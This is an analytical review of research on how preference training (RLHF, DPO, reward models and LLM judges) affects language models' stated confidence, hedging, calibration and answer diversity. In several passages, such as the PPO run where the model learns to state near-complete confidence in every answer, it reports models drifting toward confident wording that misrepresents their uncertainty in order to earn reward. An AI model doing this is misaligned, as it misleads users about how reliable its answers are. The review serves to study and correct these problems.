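Ulmer and colleagues cite two studies as signs that RLHF makes models overstate their confidence. In one, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou and three co-authors looked at when in training confident wording appears. In 2023 they gave models multiple-choice questions and asked them to express certainty or doubt in their answers. They tested three OpenAI models, which they treated as the base, fine-tuned and RLHF versions of GPT-3, and base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base and fine-tuned models used more hedges than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", and the RLHF models did the reverse. The Llama 2 chat models had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so that comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Fine-tuning may well contribute, since Ulmer and colleagues found more emphatic phrases than hedges in three of the four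 instruction datasets they examined.

Zhou and colleagues then used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score 30 common ways of phrasing a reply to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?". Plain phrasings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain phrasing would beat a hedged one about 99.7% of the time. But as the paper describes the test, each reply was only an opening such as "I think it's", with no city after it. No reply could be right or wrong, so the test did not measure how the model scores a hedge compared with an error.

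The reward model also scored emphatic phrases well below plain ones. Training a model to maximise that score would therefore teach it to drop its hedges, but not to add "I'm certain". Readers would still take its plain answers as confident. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw only the opening of a chatbot's reply and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer after 86% of the plain openings, 89% of the emphatic ones and about 10% of the hedged ones.

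The human ratings show a much weaker pattern, in which raters leaned against doubt but did not favour emphasis. Zhou and her co-authors counted phrases in the four datasets behind the reward model (two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one synthetic). Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

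If the 9% is a gap in percentage points, hedged texts won 45.5% of their comparisons with plain ones, and a score difference of about 0.18 fits that rate best. The reward model's difference was 5.89, over thirty times as large. The model may have greatly exaggerated a mild human preference for plain texts, or its scores may mean little here because bare openings are so unlike the complete answers in its training data.

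### A hedge as evidence of error

The counts in the human data did not control for correctness, and hedged answers are wrong more often. In Zhou's tests, models were right in 53% of their emphatic answers and 32% of their hedged ones. *Wrong with Confidence* reports a similar gap for recent models, with 64.0% of hedged answers wrong, against 40.2% of unhedged ones. Raters who simply preferred right answers would therefore reject hedged ones more often.

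By a rough calculation, this could explain the whole human gap. If we pair hedged and unhedged answers at random, using the error rates from *Wrong with Confidence*, only the unhedged answer is right in 38% of pairs and only the hedged one in 14%. A rater who ignores tone, picks the right answer 69% of the time when only one is right, and chooses at random otherwise will prefer the hedged answer in 45.5% of all pairs. The effect would be smaller in real data, where both answers address the same question and so are more often right or wrong together. Even so, the ratings are compatible with raters who don't mind hedges.

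Tone is still a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* rated how certain each answer sounded on a three-level scale, and this rating separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of just 0.064 between how assertive a model's wording is and how certain the model is internally. A judge who marks down every hedged answer will therefore also mark down many right ones.

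### The same answer with two confidence scores

The other study that Ulmer and colleagues cite held the answer fixed. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used RewardBench, a public set of prompts that each come with a better response ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, and then appended a random score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. They ran four conditions:

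| Condition | One response | The other response |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen, no score | Rejected, no score |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen, low score | Rejected, high score |
| Chosen with confidence | Chosen, high score | The same response, low score |
| Rejected with confidence | Rejected, high score | The same response, low score |

They tested ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and a DPO-trained version of Tülu 2, whose probabilities can serve as a reward. When given only the answers, both models usually scored the chosen response higher. When the two responses were identical, both consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the response was a rejected one. In the reversed condition, both favoured the rejected response far more often than they had with answers only.

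It makes sense to reward high confidence in a good answer. The fault is in rewarding it in rejected responses too, where a sound judge would favour the lower number. The reversed condition comes closest to comparing honest doubt with confident error, but a rejected response is only one that somebody liked less, and it need not be false. One of the prompts, for example, asks how to detail a car. A good answer with a confidence of 2 out of 10 is also badly underconfident, so a judge has some reason to mark it down.

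### What training did to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues next trained two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. They tested each model's stated confidence on six datasets, with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning, for twelve tests per model. They write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration compared with the fine-tuned starting point, but Llama3-8B's calibration mostly improved, with lower ECE after PPO in nine of the twelve tests. For Mistral-7B's direct answers, ECE rose on five of the six datasets, but each time by less than 0.02.

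The results for Llama3-8B's direct answers on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, show what happened. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives the third column:

| Training | Accuracy | Implied confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 92.6% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 93.7% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
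| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 99.7% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO with repaired reward model | 77.1% | 89.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO with adjusted reward | 77.0% | 81.6% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Ordinary PPO raised the model's confidence by about one point and its accuracy by nearly five. This narrowed the gap between the two, so the model was better calibrated than before even though it was more confident.

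The evidence of harm is in the third row. The researchers added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the same unrepaired reward model. The model learned to state almost complete confidence in every answer, and its scores became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In nine of the twelve tests, Llama3-8B had a higher ECE after this training than the fine-tuned model did. The reward model's bias therefore seems to have caused most of the harm when the policy could earn reward during training by stating a confidence score.

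Leng and colleagues note that the data for training reward models rarely includes requests for a confidence score, so a reward model may never have learned what "Confidence: 2" should mean after a bad answer. Developers can fill this gap in the data, so it fits the reading of "inherently" as "under current practice" better than the reading as "with any preference signal".

### Two repairs and a revealing control

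Leng and colleagues filled the gap in two ways. In the version that repairs the reward model, they gave each training response a high score in one copy and a low score in another. They then trained the reward model further with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term trains the reward model to favour high confidence after a chosen response, and the second trains it to favour low confidence after a rejected one. Neither term requires knowing the correct answer.

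The other version leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence, obtains a score r̂ for the answer by itself, and compares this with a running average Δ of recent scores. The final reward is

r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(c − 0.5)

where c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With an average of 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 4 if the model states full confidence and 2 if it states none. An answer that scores 1 earns 0 with full confidence and 2 with none.

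On direct answers, both repairs gave Llama3-8B a lower ECE than the fine-tuned model on all six datasets. General chat quality hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the model scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, and 8.05 and 7.87 with the repairs. But neither repair raised AUROC on CommonsenseQA above the fine-tuned model's. The models had learned to state lower confidence overall without getting better at distinguishing what they knew from what they didn't.

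The adjusted reward is also not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in c, so a model maximises its reward by stating full confidence whenever its expected score is above average and zero confidence otherwise. An ECE of 0.046 with such a low AUROC means training stopped well short of that extreme, but longer training could push the model towards it.

The researchers also added the two confidence terms to DPO, starting from a version of Mistral-7B that had already been trained with DPO. As a control, they trained that model further with ordinary DPO on the same responses. They had selected many of the response pairs because the chosen response was clearly better.

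The control, which was extra training with ordinary DPO, matters more to this question than the repair does. The model's first DPO training had raised ECE in six tests and lowered it in six. The extra DPO lowered it in all twelve, each time to below the fine-tuned model's level. For direct answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ECE was 0.331 after fine-tuning, 0.291 after the first DPO training and 0.212 after the extra DPO. With the confidence terms, it was 0.104. On direct answers to science questions, however, the repaired version had a higher ECE than the control (0.097 against 0.015). These results come from a single model with 7 billion parameters, but they show that ordinary preference optimisation can make stated confidence more accurate.

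### Errors that confident wording hides

So far the bias has concerned the hedge itself. Tone can also change how many errors raters notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five chatbots summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. Hidden instructions told the chatbots to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then looked for factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the results were:

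| Instruction | Answers crowdworkers marked as false | Answers the researchers marked as false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

Crowdworkers marked the cautious answers as false over three times as often as the authoritative ones, although the cautious answers were actually false about half as often. If every error they marked was real, the ratio in the last column estimates the share of errors they caught, which is d in the earlier worked model. The estimates are rough because the researchers checked 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, so each of their percentages rests on about 60.

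If an answer that seems right gets a reward of 1 and one that seems wrong gets −1, as in the worked model, the authoritative answers would average 0.96 and the cautious ones 0.86. Raters who trust assertive answers more would therefore give the less accurate style a higher reward, even if they don't dislike hedging.

Another part of the study suggests why. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no less factual than usual, and crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge the details. A hesitant tone could worsen that impression in the same way.

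Crowdworkers also gave assertive answers higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation does not show that tone caused the higher marks. For the same quality, answers from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than those from Llama 2 13B Chat. Hosking and colleagues offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because Llama 2 had gone through RLHF while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores. The evidence is weak because the two models differ in many other ways.

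### What declining to answer costs

When a model declines to answer a question, raters have no content to check, so the score depends on how much they dislike getting no answer. Hosking and colleagues measured something close to this in an earlier experiment with 900 responses. One group of crowdworkers marked each response for ten kinds of fault, and another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each fault lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, much more than factual errors did.

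This is weaker support than it appears for the claim that raters punish ignorance more than error, because refusals are easier to notice than factual errors. Everyone notices a refusal, whereas the estimate for factual errors averages over errors that raters noticed and errors they missed. In the worked model, this corresponds to multiplying the penalty for an error by d. The people marking faults also agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable marking tends to make an effect look smaller than it is.

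A refusal is also not quite an admission of ignorance. The example the crowdworkers saw was "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that", in reply to a request that a chatbot should be able to handle. Raters might be kinder to "I don't know" when the question is obscure. But the cautious instruction in the later experiment raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so a developer who asks for more doubt may also get more refusals, which raters will mark down.

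### A hedged truth against a confident error

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) makes the comparison needed to test DeVilling's claim, but with language models as the judges, which developers often use in place of human raters. In part of the paper's benchmark, EMBER, a judge sees an instruction with one right and one wrong response and has to pick the right one. The researchers added hedges or emphatic phrases to either response without changing its content. For example, one instruction is to find the first prime number above 50. The right response gives 53 but opens with "I'm not sure", and the wrong one gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty".

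The table shows how often each judge picked the right response:

| Judge | Both plain | Right one hedged, wrong one emphatic | Right one hedged, wrong one plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 75.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% |

Every judge chose the correct response less often when it was hedged, but all except the smallest, Llama-3-8B, still chose it more often than the wrong one. Llama-3-8B favoured the wrong response only when that response was unhedged.

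We can put both costs on the Bradley–Terry scale by taking the log odds of each percentage. For GPT-4o, being right was worth log(93.3/6.7), or about 2.6. With a hedge on the right response, the advantage fell to log(88.3/11.7), or about 2.0, so the hedge cost 0.6. For Llama-3-8B, being right was worth 1.2 and the hedge cost 1.3. (These are averages over many questions, so they only approximate what happens on any one of them.)

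Some of that penalty is unrelated to doubt. Adding an emphatic phrase to the right response also made GPT-4o less likely to choose it over a plainly worded error, with a penalty of about 0.3, half that for a hedge. GPT-4o may mark down any added wording. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a small example of this in a reward model that the researchers built from the open model Qwen3-32B to track how its score changes through a response. For a question about the capital of Italy, the plain answer "Rome" scored highest. With "It is Rome", the score dropped during "It is" and rose sharply at "Rome". False additions, such as calling Rome "The City of Love", lowered the score. The reward model therefore penalised both padding and an error in this example, which included no hedges.

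### When the judge has the answer

Giving judges a reference answer doesn't necessarily remove the penalty for hedging. In another part of EMBER, judges compared each response with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's right answers without a hedge but only 47.8% with one. For GPT-4o, acceptance fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, while for GPT-4-turbo it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. One of the hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge might treat as a failure to answer. Still, a developer who uses such a judge to score answers against references could accidentally teach a model to stop hedging.

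Human annotators did not make this mistake. Nine of them graded similar answers against a reference answer, and their verdicts matched the benchmark's labels for 87.3% of plain answers, 87.3% of emphatic ones and 87.0% of hedged ones. The paper concludes that human judges are not biased against hedges, but the test supports only the narrower claim that people who know the right answer need not penalise hedging. The annotators had to judge only correctness, whereas ordinary raters often don't know the answer and choose whichever response they like better.

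### Where doubt costs more than error

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a case that does fit DeVilling's claim. In a joint task, hedging some correct turns reduced the other side's acceptance of them from 87% to 49%. The other side accepted unhedged incorrect turns slightly more often than hedged correct ones, at 57%, but these figures come from 13 correct turns and 29 incorrect ones, too few to establish so small a difference.

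Hedging has a larger effect when two responses are close in quality. The EMBER researchers had Llama-3-70B compare ordinary responses from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both, one or neither might be right. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its responses. On the Bradley–Terry scale, its advantage was about 0.35 before the hedges, which lowered it by about 1.6. In the earlier test, where the responses differed much more in content, the same judge usually preferred a hedged right answer to a wrong one.

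That earlier test excluded pairs in which the right response was unclear. On harder questions, a judge gives less credit for being right but can detect a hedge just as easily. If GPT-4o always marked a hedge down by the same 0.6, it would favour a confident error over a hedged correct answer on questions where it could pick the right one of two plain answers less than about 65% of the time. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold would be about 79%.

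## Does preference training have to narrow a model's answers?

When the KL penalty is weak, preference training can produce a model that almost never hedges, even if the judge only mildly dislikes hedging. Any reward that scores some answers above others concentrates a model's answers in this way, whoever supplied the judgements. This loss of variety does not by itself cause hallucination, because the answer a model settles on can be correct.

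### The best policy for three answers

Korbak and colleagues showed that without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, because any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average score. If several answers tie for the highest score, the policy can choose among them. With the penalty, whose weight is β, the best policy is the reference model with probability shifted towards high-reward answers.

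Suppose someone asks when the bridge opened. The right answer is 1932, but the reference model leans towards 1934 and sometimes admits doubt. The judge gives the right date a slightly higher reward than the wrong one, and likes "I'm not sure" least:

| Reply | Reference model | Reward | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" (right) | 30% | 1.0 | 35.6% | 80.8% | 100% |
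| "1934" (wrong) | 50% | 0.8 | 48.5% | 18.2% | 0% |
| "I'm not sure" | 20% | 0.6 | 15.9% | 1.0% | 0% |

With β at 1, the policy stays close to the reference model and still gives the wrong date more probability than the right one. With β at 0.1, the right date gets four fifths of the probability and the admission of doubt gets almost none. This policy is much narrower than the reference model, and it also gives the wrong date far less often.

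### When the optimum has a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, asked whether the best policy under the usual objective is varied at all. They compared the probabilities of two answers under that policy, which makes the rescaling constant cancel:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

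A policy counts as varied here if every high-reward answer has a high probability. The equation gives two conditions under which the best policy has a single peak instead.

One cause of narrowing is a weak penalty combined with rewards that differ. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other.

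The other condition is that several good answers have equal rewards but the reference model strongly favours one. The reward term is then zero, so the ratio between the answers' probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, at any β. Programs that give every correct answer a reward of 1 routinely create this situation. The optimum then preserves an existing imbalance rather than narrowing the range of good answers, so "designed to mode collapse" describes the first condition better than the second.

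If two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, and the one with the lower reference probability has the higher reward, exactly one value of β makes them equally likely. For the two dates in the example, that value is 0.2/log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.39. 1934 is more likely at higher values of β, and 1932 at lower ones. The optimal policy can therefore give varied answers, but a single β will rarely make more than two of them equally likely.

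*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that, with a KL penalty, every answer the reference model might give keeps a probability above zero. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict the argument so far. But an answer with a probability of 10^-43 meets that condition and will never appear in practice.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing pressure to maximising average reward. The KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and it needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability, which leads the policy to give answers in proportion to their rewards. In the bridge example, with no KL penalty, that would mean 1932 in 42% of replies, 1934 in 33% and "I'm not sure" in 25%. The policy would still express doubt in some replies,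 but it would also give the wrong date more often than the narrow policy did at β = 0.1.

### Training that overshoots

Real training can narrow a model further than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned nothing. With the ordinary KL penalty at several strengths, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run. Most runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

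According to the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should not have changed. The starting preference also can't explain the runs that settled on 2. Some of the collapse therefore came from the training process, probably because a number that happened to come up more often in the early samples was reinforced more.

The penalty may not work as intended. Computing its exact value takes too much computation, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that several common ways of using the estimate push the model in the wrong direction on average. In one of them the push averages out to zero, which amounts to having no penalty. When models of 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained on mathematics, some of these set-ups made training unstable or caused it to break down. Standard RLHF adds the penalty to the reward, which is correct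 with the simplest estimator. The popular algorithm GRPO adds it to the loss, so it does not quite optimise the textbook objective.

To counter this narrowing, GX-Chen and colleagues also propose raising the reward of good answers to which the reference model gives low probability, by just enough to make all answers above a chosen score equally probable. With this change, many runs of the number task kept both 1 and 2. The method depends on the score to identify good answers. If a judge cannot tell 1932 from 1934 and scores both as good, the method will make the true and the false date equally common.

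### The model that had not been through RLHF

Much of the belief that RLHF narrows language models goes back to a widely read 2022 online post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When the author asked the model for a random number between 0 and 100, it chose 97 far more often than an older base model did. Many of its other replies were nearly identical from one attempt to the next, and the author attributed both patterns to RLHF.

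It then emerged that OpenAI had trained this model without RLHF, by fine-tuning it on sample answers that human labellers rated highly. The first post's author added a correction, but people kept linking RLHF with mode collapse, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, from Conjecture, an AI safety company where that author had also worked. Conjecture repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, and the fixation on 97 was gone. On another prompt, the older base model, davinci, had the least varied output of all. Across four prompts for random numbers, base models were not consistently more varied than trained ones.

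Conjecture's evidence also has weaknesses. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built the two later models from code-davinci-002, not davinci, and code-davinci-002 was not clearly the least varied model on any prompt. The reply also measured variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. One critic objected that a model can vary its words and still always reach the same ending. He cited an OpenAI model trained to write positive text, which ended every story with a wedding party.

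The correction shows that reinforcement learning did not narrow text-davinci-002's answers, but human ratings may still have done so. Imitating only the answers that labellers rate highly also trains a model to produce what judges prefer. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that imitating only high-reward answers can approximate a target distribution concentrated on high rewards. Conjecture suggests that RLHF might even narrow a model less than such fine-tuning, because ordinary fine-tuning usually has no KL penalty.

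### Before and after the preference stage

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the same model before and after RLHF, which isolates the preference stage. They used Meta's open model LLaMA 7B on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers varied in wording, meaning and logic. Answers to the same prompt varied substantially less after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Answers to different prompts also became more alike on some measures, but less so. The RLHF models also performed better, including on kinds of input absent from their training.

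The formula predicts this kind of loss for their settings. They trained the summarising model with β at 0.05. If the reward scores followed the Bradley–Terry scale, an answer preferred by 73 judges in 100 would score 1 point higher than the alternative, and that lead would multiply its odds by e^20, or nearly 500 million.

Losing some of this variety may do no harm. The measure of logical variety rises when a model's answers contradict each other. Two contradictory summaries of the same post cannot both be right, so a model that always summarised correctly would score low on this measure.

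The contrast between a base model and a finished chatbot is more striking, but harder to interpret. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B by having each invent 100 customers for a coffee machine. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35, nearly all were women, and they covered only six types.

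Each model also continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity between two continuations, where 1 means identical wording, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. The chat model's continuations fell into four groups, and when the author changed a word to steer it elsewhere, it soon returned to one of its usual versions. Although the chat model described Hopper in fewer ways, the sample continuations from both models were factually correct.

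The chat model had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so this comparison cannot show which of them narrowed its answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that the two stages affect variety differently, depending on whether it is measured in next-word probabilities or in finished texts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that attributes most of the narrowing to the preference stage, having found that SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After training, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions.

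Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can increase or reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output is more varied than the human text it is supposed to resemble, and that fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of human text whether it starts too high or too low. The training data also matters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

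Preference optimisation does not always narrow a model much. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model on real chat prompts, using two standard algorithms. Variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, but variety of wording rose from 0.41 to about 0.50. The average number of clearly different answers per prompt was 4.0 before training and between 3.9 and 4.0 after, a difference well within the margin of error. With their adjusted rewards, the average was between 4.1 and 4.6.

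Jiang, Chai and colleagues caution in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that researchers still have few good ways to measure variety in models' answers at scale, beyond narrow tasks such as generating random numbers or names. Much of the dispute over text-davinci-002 was based on such tasks.

### A taste for familiar text

The rewards themselves may reduce variety. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that the main cause of mode collapse is "typicality bias", human raters' tendency to prefer text that feels familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* summarises the finding more precisely as annotators tending to favour responses that are likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that captured these preferences perfectly would inherit the bias, and collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

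A short calculation shows how such a taste turns into narrowing. Suppose raters add a bonus for familiarity to an answer's real quality q, and that we can measure familiarity by the reference model's probability:

r(y) = q(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

If we put this reward into the formula for the best policy, the two terms containing π_ref combine:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp(q(y)/β)

A reference model might give two equally good answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. If raters have no preference for familiar answers, the split stays at 60 to 40 whatever the value of β. If they do have one, with α at 0.1, the likelier answer rises to 69% when β is 0.1 (an exponent of 2) and to 99% when β is 0.01 (an exponent of 11).

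Typicality bias comes from human judges, and a program that only checks whether an answer is correct doesn't have it. But models also narrowed in GX-Chen's number task, where a program gave the rewards, so typicality bias cannot be the only cause. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that a prompt can reverse some of the narrowing by asking the model to list a range of possible answers, with a probability for each, instead of giving a single answer. If that works, preference training has changed what the model gives by default without erasing the alternatives.

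### Where DPO sends the probability

DPO can also narrow a model's answers through its loss, which depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less likely. If the chosen answer's probability halves and the rejected one's drops to a tenth of its earlier value, the gap widens by log 5, or about 1.6, and the loss falls. The lost probability must go to answers outside the pair. Ren and Sutherland explained why it tends to go to whichever answer was already the most likely, and called this the squeezing effect.

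A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Suppose one step of training pushes down the rejected answer. The logit of every other answer then rises by η·p, where η is the size of the step and p is that answer's current probability. The rejected answer's own logit falls by η·(1 − p). Likely answers therefore get the largest increases. Here is one large step, with η at 1, after a judge has rejected the answer 1950:

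| Date | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 (wrong) | 60% | +0.60 | 70.8% |
| 1932 (right) | 25% | +0.25 | 20.8% |
| 1930 (wrong) | 10% | +0.10 | 7.2% |
| 1950 (wrong, rejected) | 5% | −0.95 | 1.3% |

The judge made no mistake, yet the right date became less likely and a different wrong date gained nearly 11 points. If the judge had rejected 1934 instead, the right date would have gained the most. The effect is therefore most harmful when the rejected answers are ones the model would rarely give. That can easily happen in DPO, which often trains on a fixed set of answers written by other models. RLHF scores answers sampled from the model being trained, so the errors it makes less likely are mostly ones that model makes.

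The table leaves out the part of the DPO loss that raises the chosen answer's probability. In a real network the answers also share weights, so changing the probability of one affects others in ways the table doesn't show.

### Narrow and right, narrow and wrong

A model that always gives its most likely answer loses variety but can gain accuracy, as in the earlier example of two possible dates. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in RLVR, where a program checks the answers. Models become more accurate on a single attempt, but often become less likely to get at least one answer right in many attempts.

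Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and each question has a single wrong answer that it gives the rest of the time. Its average accuracy is 45%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will always get the first question right and the second wrong, so its average accuracy rises to 50%. But its chance of answering the second question correctly at least once in ten attempts falls from 97% to zero.

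The narrower model is slightly better for a user who asks each question once. But before the narrowing, a user who asked the second question several times got conflicting answers, which were a warning. Now that user gets the same wrong answer every time. Korbak and colleagues mention this drawback in a footnote, noting that a model that spreads its probability over several answers lets us measure its uncertainty, even when we only want the best answer.

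*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports narrowing of this harmful kind. During RLVR, models gave fewer distinct answers than the base model, even to questions they had so far always answered wrongly. The paper's explanation is that the model learns to narrow its range of answers to questions it has solved, and this narrowing spreads to questions it has not solved. The training used no human preferences, so a judge's preference for confident answers cannot be the cause.

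Still, a narrow model is not always overconfident, because its one reply can express doubt. In the discussion of text-davinci-002, a commenter gave the example of a model that assigns a claim an 80% probability of being true. The commenter argued that a good assistant should say "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" the other 20%. Its answers would not vary at all, but they would be more honest than a mix of "Yes" and "No".

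The direction of the reward decides which of these outcomes a user gets. Here is the three-answer example again, with β at 0.1 and different judges:

| Rewards for "1932", "1934" and "I'm not sure" | "1932" (right) | "1934" (wrong) | "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 (judge can tell the dates apart) | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 (judge cannot, and dislikes doubt) | 36% | 60% | 3% |
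| 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 (judge cannot, and prefers doubt) | 13% | 22% | 65% |

All three judges make the model concentrate on fewer replies, but only the second makes it give the wrong date more often. That can happen only when the model's most likely answer is wrong and the reward ranks doubt below it. If the second judge also favours familiar text, as described above, with α at 0.1, the share of wrong answers rises to 72%, because the reference model gave 1934 a higher probability than 1932. The third judge could instead make the model express doubt too often. With β at 0.01, the model would answer "I'm not sure" almost every time, and if the judge ranked doubt first on every question, the model would do so even when it could have answered correctly.

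## Does worse calibration mean overconfidence?

As in the earlier example of two possible dates, a model that always gives its most likely answer looks overconfident by its token probabilities, whether or not the text its users see expresses certainty. The best-known evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident comes from token probabilities, so it may only show that these models consistently give their most likely answer, which is less worrying than false confidence.

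### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's probabilities against its accuracy before and after post-training, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI grouped the answer options (A, B, C and D) by the probability the model gave them, then worked out how often the options in each group were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training, which is almost perfect, and 0.074 afterwards.

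The report gives this result just after warning that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong". But it also says that the base and RLHF models did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training changed the model's probabilities without much changing how many questions it answered correctly.

A rough calculation suggests what happened. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one option and is right 86.4% of the time, which was GPT-4's score on MMLU. The options it chooses are right 13.6 percentage points less often than their probability implies. Each of the other three has a probability of zero but is right about 4.5% of the time. Averaged over all four options, the gap is 0.068, close to the 0.074 in the plot. GPT-4's ECE is therefore about what we would expect from a model that had learned to commit itself to its best guess. (The match is only approximate, because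 the model's accuracy on the part of MMLU in the plot may have been different.)

### Raising the temperature

A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had reported a similar problem in Anthropic's models. The largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that listed the options by letter. RLHF versions of these models looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, without any retraining, mostly fixed this on three tests.

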